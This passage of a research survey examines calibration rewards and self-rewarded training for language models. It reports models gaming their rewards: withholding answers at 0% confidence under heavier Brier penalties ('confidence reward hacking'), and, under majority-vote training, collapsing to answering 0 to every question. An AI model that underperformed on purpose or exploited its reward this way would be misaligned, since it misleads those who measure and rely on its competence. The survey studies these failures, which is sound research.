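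In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) produced this result in practice. They took a language model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further with the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

The underlying problem, already known in forecasting theory, is that proper scoring rules assume the forecast cannot influence the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption, a strictly proper rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that when forecasts do influence outcomes, the best-scoring report generally differs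 from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no outcomes, they showed that some rules can bring the two arbitrarily close if the forecast has only limited influence. An agent's forecast of its own success can affect the outcome even if the agent always tries its best. For example, a person who sees a forecast of 20% may step in to help, and the attempt may then succeed because the forecast was low.

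### Rewarding success as well

Adding Y to the reward removes the incentive to fail. The expected reward becomes

p + 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = 1 + p² − (c − p)².

If the agent reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 1 + p², which rises with its chance of success, p. The agent with a 30% chance of success now earns 1.09 on average by trying and 1 by failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and leave out the constant 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little information. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence in the answer.

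The table compares RLCR with other ways of training the same model. The last two columns are averages over six question sets that the model had not trained on, including ones on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
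| Correctness reward, then a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, then Brier reward on the analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and gave the best calibration. But a model could achieve much of that improvement without distinguishing between questions. If it was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence, its ECE would be 0. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, which accounts for most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned which answers to doubt.

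The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR did not outperform a separate classifier in every setting. With training on mathematics, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR reached 0.67, both with an ECE of 0.10. RLCR also improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B, less than it improved the earlier model. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR, compared with 0.36 with correctness training, and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.53. Later methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) build on the same sum of correctness and Brier rewards.

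### Withheld guesses

Whether the reward discourages deliberate failure depends on the relative weights of its parts. If the Brier penalty counts k times as much as success, an honest agent with probability p of success has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p), while an agent that fails on purpose and states 0% confidence earns 0. With k = 2, the honest reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the agent does best by deliberately failing those questions. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, raises that threshold to about 65%.

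Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They prove that a proper rule avoids it if, at a confidence near 0%, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition because the two earn the same. Doubling the penalty breaks the condition, since the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

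They trained three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters with various rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
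| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Tan and colleagues also looked at individual responses from the end of training. On one question, all eight attempts gave nearly the same answer, with 60 or 70% confidence. On another, two attempts answered "Hog" with 60 and 70% confidence, while the other six gave responses such as "Unknown" with 0%, so the model could evidently make a guess but usually didn't.

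A user may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess, and a designer can explicitly reward abstention. But abstention is a misleading measure of competence, because an agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success and then answers "Unknown" makes its forecast true even if it could have answered correctly. An agent that used such forecasts to choose what to practice would treat the question as beyond its ability.

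The theory does not predict when the problem will appear. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty left Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy nearly unchanged, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to almost zero. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, trained on the harder set without collapsing.

A reward that passes the test can still do little to encourage a model to try hard questions. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the time before training, 6% after training on correctness alone and 25% after training on the RLCR reward. This may be because, on a question with a 10% chance of success, trying adds 0.10 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.01 to the expected RLCR reward, so training does little to reinforce answering.

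Even if a reward has the right optimum, training may not find it. In some runs, the average stated confidence settled near 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 for hundreds of steps while accuracy rose. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence, so Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was using a scale of 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs.

### Confidence at every step

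RLCR trains one confidence estimate per answer. During a long task, an agent needs an estimate at each step, but individual steps are hard to grade because many routes can lead to the goal. Hathidara therefore scores the confidence at every step against the final outcome. If an attempt fails after 20 steps, all 20 stated confidences receive the Brier reward for Y = 0.

He tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventure games), and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In the first experiments, the model learned from recorded attempts and did not act on its own outputs. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the final outcome from any step of a new recording.

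| | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Token entropy before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After training, the tenth of steps with the highest confidence came from attempts that succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average. But the simple predictor, which uses only step number and output length, did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a late step is a sign of failure. After Hathidara removed what step number and output length could explain, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. Training had therefore added some information beyond those two measures.

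Token entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy is treated as a prediction of success. This measure requires no training, yet in ALFWorld it predicted success better than the trained confidence did. In the other two environments, training reduced its AUROC to 0.40 and 0.43, which means that entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones.

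The choice of scoring rule made little difference to AUROC in WebShop. Six forms of the calibration reward gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping uncertainty, compared with 0.56 for training without a calibration reward. One of the six was the absolute-error reward, which favours stating 0% or 100%. AUROC does not measure calibration, so the six may differ in how well calibrated they are.

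Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld and tested it on 128 new tasks. He compared four variants of the Brier reward, each with an extra term to keep the confidences from bunching together. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the success rate stayed near 20%.

Much of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning that most steps belong to failed attempts, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. Training lowered that average to between 8 and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054.

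The extra term also distorted some of the forecasts. In the simplest variant, it added 0.4c(1 − c) to the reward, which moves the best report from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent certain to fail would maximize its reward by stating 14% confidence. The two variants with this term had an average confidence of 16%, compared with 8% for the two that rewarded differences between attempts.

The first three steps give better evidence, because step number barely helps predict success there. AUROC over these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the most confident tenth of these early steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

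### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can forecast its own success well because it knows which tasks are hard or because it can tell that the present attempt is going wrong. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that a single AUROC can hide the difference. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, it is right nine times and its confidence is always 1. On the second, it is right once and its confidence is always 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, so the confidence does not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

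Hathidara had the ALFWorld agent attempt each task several times to separate the two abilities. In the first three steps, the AUROC for telling tasks apart was 0.83 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 after, although only one variant's gain was statistically clear. The AUROC for telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task did not reliably improve; it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

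The clearest change came at the first step, where overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In one check before training, in which the model always chose its most likely words, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of every task. It could already rank tasks after some feedback from the environment, and training let it rank them earlier.

The training method helps explain why the gain was in judging tasks rather than individual attempts. The agent made six attempts at each training task. If all six failed, every step of every attempt had the same outcome, so training lowered the agent's confidence on that task from the first step. Six failures also provide no contrast between a good attempt and a bad one. Hathidara suggests that training attempt-level judgement needs signals that compare attempts at the same task.

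TextWorld was a partial exception. Live training there raised the AUROC within tasks by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole episodes. The early average was about 0.51, close to chance. The agent rewarded only for format did about as well, so the improvement may not come from the calibration reward.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models with no confidence training. They tested four measures of certainty based on token probabilities in five models, using mathematics and science questions. Averaged over the question sets, every measure in every model distinguished questions the model would usually get right from those it would usually get wrong better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. In one model, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing answers to the same question.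 Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

To save computation, they used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. This method generated 82% less text than a majority vote over 256 answers and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

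An agent choosing what to practise needs to know how difficult each task is, because competence C(g) describes a goal and not a single attempt. To decide whether to abandon an attempt, the agent must judge how that particular attempt is going. For example, a robot arm that knows it opens the drawer half the time still has to detect that its gripper has slipped off the handle.

### Outcomes and agreement

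All of this training depends on true outcomes. The question-answering models learned from answer keys, and Hathidara's agents learned from the environment's goal check. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, but makes an exception for calibration because a model cannot compute whether its own answers are correct, so it needs an outside source of truth.

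An agent without that source could replace Y with a signal it can compute, such as whether an answer matches its own majority answer. The Brier algebra still applies, but the best report is now the probability a that the answer matches the majority:

1 − a(1 − a) − (c − a)².

If the agent gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times in ten, the reward trains it to state 90% confidence for that question. The agent learns to predict accurately how often its answers will agree with each other, whether or not they are correct.

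*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement as a training target but states that it "is not a correctness probability". Across 36 combinations of model and question set, average agreement tended to follow average accuracy. Such averages can hide confident mistakes on individual questions, and only labelled examples can show how often these occur. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measures them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with nine attempts at each problem. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one 28.4% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B.

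Labels do not help if the training examples lack variety. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state the share of its ten sampled answers that were correct. Nearly all the selected training examples had high shares, so the best strategy was to state 95% for every question.

### Transfer to tasks nobody marks

An agent could also learn to judge itself on tasks with known outcomes and apply that ability to tasks without them. In the RLCR results, the model ranked its answers about as well on the six other sets of questions as on HotpotQA (AUROC was 0.68 and 0.69), but its confidence percentages no longer matched its success rates (ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the others).

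A good result on a single new task can also be a coincidence. The correctness-trained model gave confidences of 85 to 100% on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions only because it happened to get about 90% of them right.

Tests from 2026 found partial transfer:

- *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Calibration improved on science and general-knowledge questions too, though clear errors remained.
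- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains confidence on labelled examples. When the model averaged its stated confidence over the attempts that gave its majority answer, this training cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts confidence from a model's internal representations. Transfer worked between similar sets of questions, but gains were inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

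Keeping the assessor separate from the policy may help. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion model to estimate confidence while the main model learns mathematics. The companion's advantage over other methods grew when the researchers moved it to factual questions. The companion also worked on models trained in other ways, but less well the more their internal representations differed from those it had learned on. That limit affects any agent that keeps learning, because its representations keep changing.

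Learning a new skill can also undo calibration. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained models first on using software tools and then on chemistry questions. Ordinary training on chemistry restored accuracy but left confidence poorly calibrated, which the paper calls "calibration forgetting". A method that set confidence targets from the model's measured success rates reached the same accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13.

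*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports the test closest to an agent's real work. Its calibrator trained on seven sets of questions, then estimated confidence on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants that was not in its training data. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 of a similar calibrator trained directly on GAIA. Transfer worked best between tasks that required similar kinds of thinking.

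The researchers could measure these errors only because they had the answers. An agent on ungraded tasks cannot tell whether its calibration has carried over as well as it did on GAIA or as poorly as RLCR's did. Grading a sample of 100 attempts would estimate its true success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is enough to detect average overconfidence of 20 points but not an error of three or four.

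## What happens when an agent learns from its own assessment?

An agent that cannot check its outcomes can still train by using its own assessment of each attempt as the reward. Most research on this idea trains language models on mathematics problems and rewards agreement between attempts, which an earlier section used only to estimate accuracy. Training on agreement often raises accuracy at first, sometimes by as much as training on an answer key. But it also raises agreement directly, so agreement may become useless as a measure of what the agent has learned, even while the agent is learning from it.

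### Training on the majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program reads the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label. Solutions without a readable answer get no vote.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
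4. A reinforcement learning update makes a solution more likely if it scored above the average for its problem, and less likely if it scored below.

The updated model then votes on new problems. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in the answer 12 and the rest end in various other answers. The average reward is 0.625, so a solution ending in 12 scores about 0.4 above average and any other about 0.6 below. The update makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not 12 is correct. Ordinary training differs only in step 2, where an answer key supplies the label.

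Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on the MATH set (12,000 problems) or on 919 problems from past AIME competitions, it matched the best results of training with the answer key.

The result was different on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with the answer key, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 rounds and then fell sharply. Training on the answer key kept improving the model, and the self-assessment peak was about 75% of the level that training eventually reached. At 16 problems per round, the model had seen at most 9,600 problems when the decline began, less than one pass through the set. On MATH, a similar collapse came after more than two passes.

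As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose, and the model's outputs moved far from those of the original model. By the end, it wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

### Why one answer to everything earns full reward

The expected reward on a problem is roughly the share of solutions that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that solves every problem gets a reward of 1 per solution, but so does a model that makes the same mistake every time or answers 0 to every question. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives varied wrong answers otherwise gets only 0.6.

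When a model trains on many problems, the easiest way to earn a reward of 1 may be to learn to give the same answer to all of them. A model that always answers 0 produces a unanimous vote even on new problems, while learning to be consistent on one problem helps little with the next. Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard problems speed up the collapse because consistency is easier to learn than the solutions. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by the size of the majority, the model continued to improve over three passes.

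Once a model has collapsed, the votes cannot reverse it. If all 32 solutions score 1, each score equals the average, and the reward produces no update. The only remaining update comes from a penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty was very weak in these experiments.

Shafayat and colleagues also had the original model vote once on every problem and used those votes as fixed labels for training. Accuracy rose about as high as with votes retaken during training, and training stayed stable. Fixed labels can be wrong, but the model cannot change them by answering 0 more often.

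*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) described how a model could exploit majority voting, for example by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, later observed this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because the model's other attempts at each question also gave 0 as the final answer.

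On these questions, the model would score 100% for competence if judged by agreement between its attempts, and 0% if judged against an answer key. Neither score would show that it could still work through the questions.

Whether majority-vote training helps depends on the model. Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved steadily. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science before collapsing after about 500 steps, and a Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. A related Llama model did benefit after the researchers trained it on worked reasoning, and it gained more if they also gave it extra mathematical text beforehand.

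### The sharpening argument

He and colleagues attribute both the early gains and the collapse to what they call sharpening, in which training on intrinsic rewards makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. They start from a common training objective, the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that policy.

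Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If the current policy is the reference, and the votes stay fixed until the model reaches the best policy for this objective, the new share is

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Equivalently, moving from p to p* multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). A real update moves p only part of the way to p*, so p* is an upper limit. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds by at most 2.72. The table starts with the majority answer at a share of 0.60 and a rival answer at 0.30.

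| Updates | Majority answer, at most | Rival answer at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 97% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 2% if the rival answer is right. The model agrees with itself equally often in both cases.

He and colleagues prove that the majority share approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout and each update covers at least a minimum fraction of the distance to p*. The first assumption is plausible when the model makes many attempts, but when the vote is close among eight attempts, the majority answer can easily change. The second assumption treats each question separately, although training on one question also changes the answers to others.

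The assumptions were checked on four problems, with training on one problem at a time and 1,024 attempts per update. At the start, the most frequent answer to each problem had a share of only 7 to 15%, so none was a majority. Each remained the most frequent, and after 50 updates their shares had reached 98.5 to 99.8%.

The formula is little help in predicting how fast this happens in practice. Shafayat and colleagues set their penalty, β, to 0.001, which is so small that the upper limit is practically 1 after a single update. The actual pace depends on the size of the updates and how they affect other questions.

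### How intrinsic rewards fail

Sharpening does not require votes. He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Four of these rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes.

| Reward | What raises it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the model's most frequent answer | Gradual decline in accuracy |
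| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline in accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Overly short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The short answers and the repetition both result from how the reward is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token solution and about 0.00003 for a 100-token solution, so the probability reward favours short solutions. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 20-token solution has token probabilities of 0.7. If the model adds 80 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean rises from 0.70 to 0.92, although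 the solution is no better.

An assessor that monitored only the reward would record steady improvement in each case. Response length and repetition are easy to measure without labels, so an agent could track them to detect these two failures. A gradual decline under majority voting produces no such sign.

He and colleagues also varied the temperature, batch size, number of attempts and strength of the penalty. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings they found, majority-vote training lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems, before it collapsed.

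The time to collapse differs between models and seems to indicate how much they could gain from training on an answer key. Seven models, trained with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more from training on an answer key, and measuring the time to collapse used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. He et al. describe the test as label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards, measured against the answer key, drops below 1%, so locating it precisely requires labels.

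### Single problems and small sets

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 mathematics problems. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward and checked the answer the model gave when it always chose its most likely token. In 22 cases, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

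The exceptions depended on which attempt earned the highest reward. In the two problems that improved, the model's usual answer was wrong, but its most confident attempt was usually right. In the problem that got worse, the most confident attempt alternated between right and wrong.

Training on one problem could also correct the model's answer to another. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong. During this training, the model's answers to two other problems changed from incorrect to correct. The sharpening formula cannot describe this effect because it includes only one question.

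Training on small sets of problems also avoided the general collapse. He et al. trained with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps in each run. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did.

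Shafayat et al. saw the same stability when they trained directly on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, after which the rewards are all equal and the updates stop. In a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems that it answers inconsistently, so training continues to push it toward consistency. He et al. found that the model also moved less from its starting point when trained on 32 problems than on 512.

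A stable training run can still produce a badly wrong self-assessment. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was initially wrong and trained it only on those. After 100 steps, all 32 majority answers were still wrong, but the model's confidence in them, measured by agreement among its answers, was approaching 100%. Its accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems had nevertheless improved.

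### When wrong votes cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for such gains in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that a wrong vote's effect on its own problem matters less than what it adds to the other votes in the same batch. They begin with evidence that self-labelled training often works well. In published results they collected for Self-Rewarded Training, four models achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from training with an answer key.

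A training update is a vector that lists the change to each parameter in the model. The update for a batch is the sum of the vectors for its problems. For each problem, the majority vote gives the same vector as the answer key unless the majority is wrong, in which case the two differ by an error vector.

What matters is whether the errors point in a common direction. If B arrows have length s and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the squared length of their sum is

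B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)ρ).

The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With 256 arrows of length 1, the sum has length 16 if ρ, the average cosine between pairs, is 0, and about 40 if ρ is 0.02. So in a large batch, even a slight shared direction dominates the sum, while unrelated arrows largely cancel.

Before training, the answer-key arrows in Qwen3-4B-Base had an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. The errors in the majority-vote arrows had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 on those two sets of problems, about the same as for a random reward.

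Suppose, for example, that 40% of the votes are wrong, the answer-key arrows have an average cosine of 0.02, and the errors are as long as those arrows. The table shows how far the batch update shifts sideways, as a fraction of the answer-key update's length.

| | 256 problems | 2,560 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no shared direction | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Errors with an average cosine of 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

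Larger batches steadily reduce the effect of unrelated errors. But when errors share a direction, the sideways push levels off, here at 0.40, and adding more problems to the batch doesn't reduce it further.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can improve on a wrongly labelled problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong but at least one attempt was right. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong vote.

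### Comparing the two updates

Wilson and colleagues needed to separate errors in the votes from sampling noise, because even two answer-key updates calculated from different problems do not point in exactly the same direction. Across their models, the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84.

They therefore divided the problems into halves and calculated three cosines between one half and the other. X compares a majority-vote update with an answer-key update, Y compares two answer-key updates, and Z compares two majority-vote updates. The ratio

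c = X/√(YZ)

estimates the cosine that the two kinds of update would have if the number of problems were unlimited. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. Across five models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. In the least certain case, the interval ran from 0.92 to 1.07.

In a further test, Wilson and colleagues varied which verdicts were wrong while keeping the number of errors about the same. They started with correct verdicts on the same set of responses and reversed some, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right.

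| Verdicts reversed | c, reversed at random | c, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If each verdict has a probability ε of being reversed at random, the expected update keeps the direction of the answer-key update but is 1 − 2ε times as long, or 0.4 times at a 30% reversal rate. The estimate of 1.04 was too noisy to give a reliable interval. Reversals that depend on length reward the same habit on every problem, and when about 30% of verdicts were reversed this way, the update pointed slightly away from the answer-key direction.

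By this account, an assessor's error rate is a poor guide to whether its verdicts are safe to train on. Majority voting was wrong on 7.5% of these responses, yet its c was 0.997, compared with 0.98 for a learned reward model, 0.90 for a self-certainty reward and −0.42 for a reward based on length alone. The success detector that accepted wrong drawers, described in an earlier section, is probably similar to the length reward, because its errors repeatedly favoured the same behaviour.

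In experiments that partly support this view, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer to a chosen share of problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. In mathematics, the Llama models' training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that the models were memorising the answers they were given.

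### Why the equivalence is local

The cosine compares two updates from the same version of the model, so it doesn't show that two models trained separately, one on votes and one on the answer key, will end up the same. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways, using the same problems in the same order, with 256 per step.

After 20 steps, the average accuracy of a single attempt on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points for the model trained on votes and 26 for the model trained with the answer key. The difference was larger for the majority answer from 64 attempts, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the answer key. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

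Training did correct some wrong majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them (20%), compared with about 7% when new attempts were drawn without further training. None of the 66 was deliberately used in training, though a check found that one to three of the 134 hardest test problems overlapped with the training set. Removing those did not materially change the result.

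Small errors also accumulate. Over steps 3 to 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer-key updates. The errors therefore pointed slightly in the same direction, and their sum grew a little faster than it would have by chance. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close the gap between the two models, so noise within each batch is unlikely to be the main cause.

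The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy is the most direct evidence about self-assessment. Both models started with a reward about 9 points higher than their accuracy. The gap stayed at 9 to 10 points in the model trained on the answer key but grew to 15 in the model trained on votes. A correction fitted at the start would therefore have remained roughly valid only for the model trained on the answer key.

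Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, in short runs without a penalty for moving away from the original model. They also measured plain gradients, but the optimiser used in training rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, which can change its direction.

### How far the two accounts are compatible

He et al. and Wilson et al. agree that voting cannot add knowledge to a fixed model, but they differ on what training does when the majority vote on a question is wrong. In He et al.'s theorem, the wrong answer becomes more common with every update, but in Wilson et al.'s measurements, the effect of the rest of the batch usually outweighs that of the wrong vote. The theorem assumes steady progress towards the majority answer, which may not hold in Wilson et al.'s setting.

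Which account applies depends partly on batch size. When a batch contains one problem, no other problem can outweigh its vote, and He and colleagues' experiments on single problems mostly showed sharpening. In batches of eight, a problem's own arrow accounted for 3% to 30% of the change in its answers, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction of the answer-key arrows starts to dominate at about 37 to 66 problems. Self-Rewarded Training used 16 per update, so its wrong votes would have cancelled less within each update, although some would have cancelled across updates.

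The two studies also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues took their last measurements after about 5,000 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600. Until that peak, votes had worked about as well as the answer key in the second study too, so the results do not conflict. The comparison is rough because the models, problems and batch sizes differed.

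Neither account fully explains the collapse to a constant answer. Sharpening each question separately would leave the model with a different fixed answer to each one, and errors that cancel would not cause a collapse at all. A possible explanation combines the two. Early wrong votes are spread over many different answers, so their effects mostly cancel. Once an answer such as 0 starts to win on many questions, the wrong votes on those questions all reinforce it. Their effects then add up, making 0 more common and more likely to win other votes. This remains a conjecture because Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop before any such collapse.

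Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when a model revisits the same problems until the labels' errors build up, whereas He and colleagues found small sets of problems safer than large ones. Both can be right, because the model settled on wrong answers to the 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong, but the damage did not spread to other problems. An agent that needs to assess those 32 problems would still be misled.

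Voting again during training teaches the agent more at each step than keeping fixed labels, but it also lets the agent change its own labels. Fixed labels kept Shafayat and colleagues' model stable. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as new votes (33% of majorities were right, against 35%) but produced only 63% of the update that an answer key would have given, compared with 98% for new votes.

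### Agents that write their own tasks

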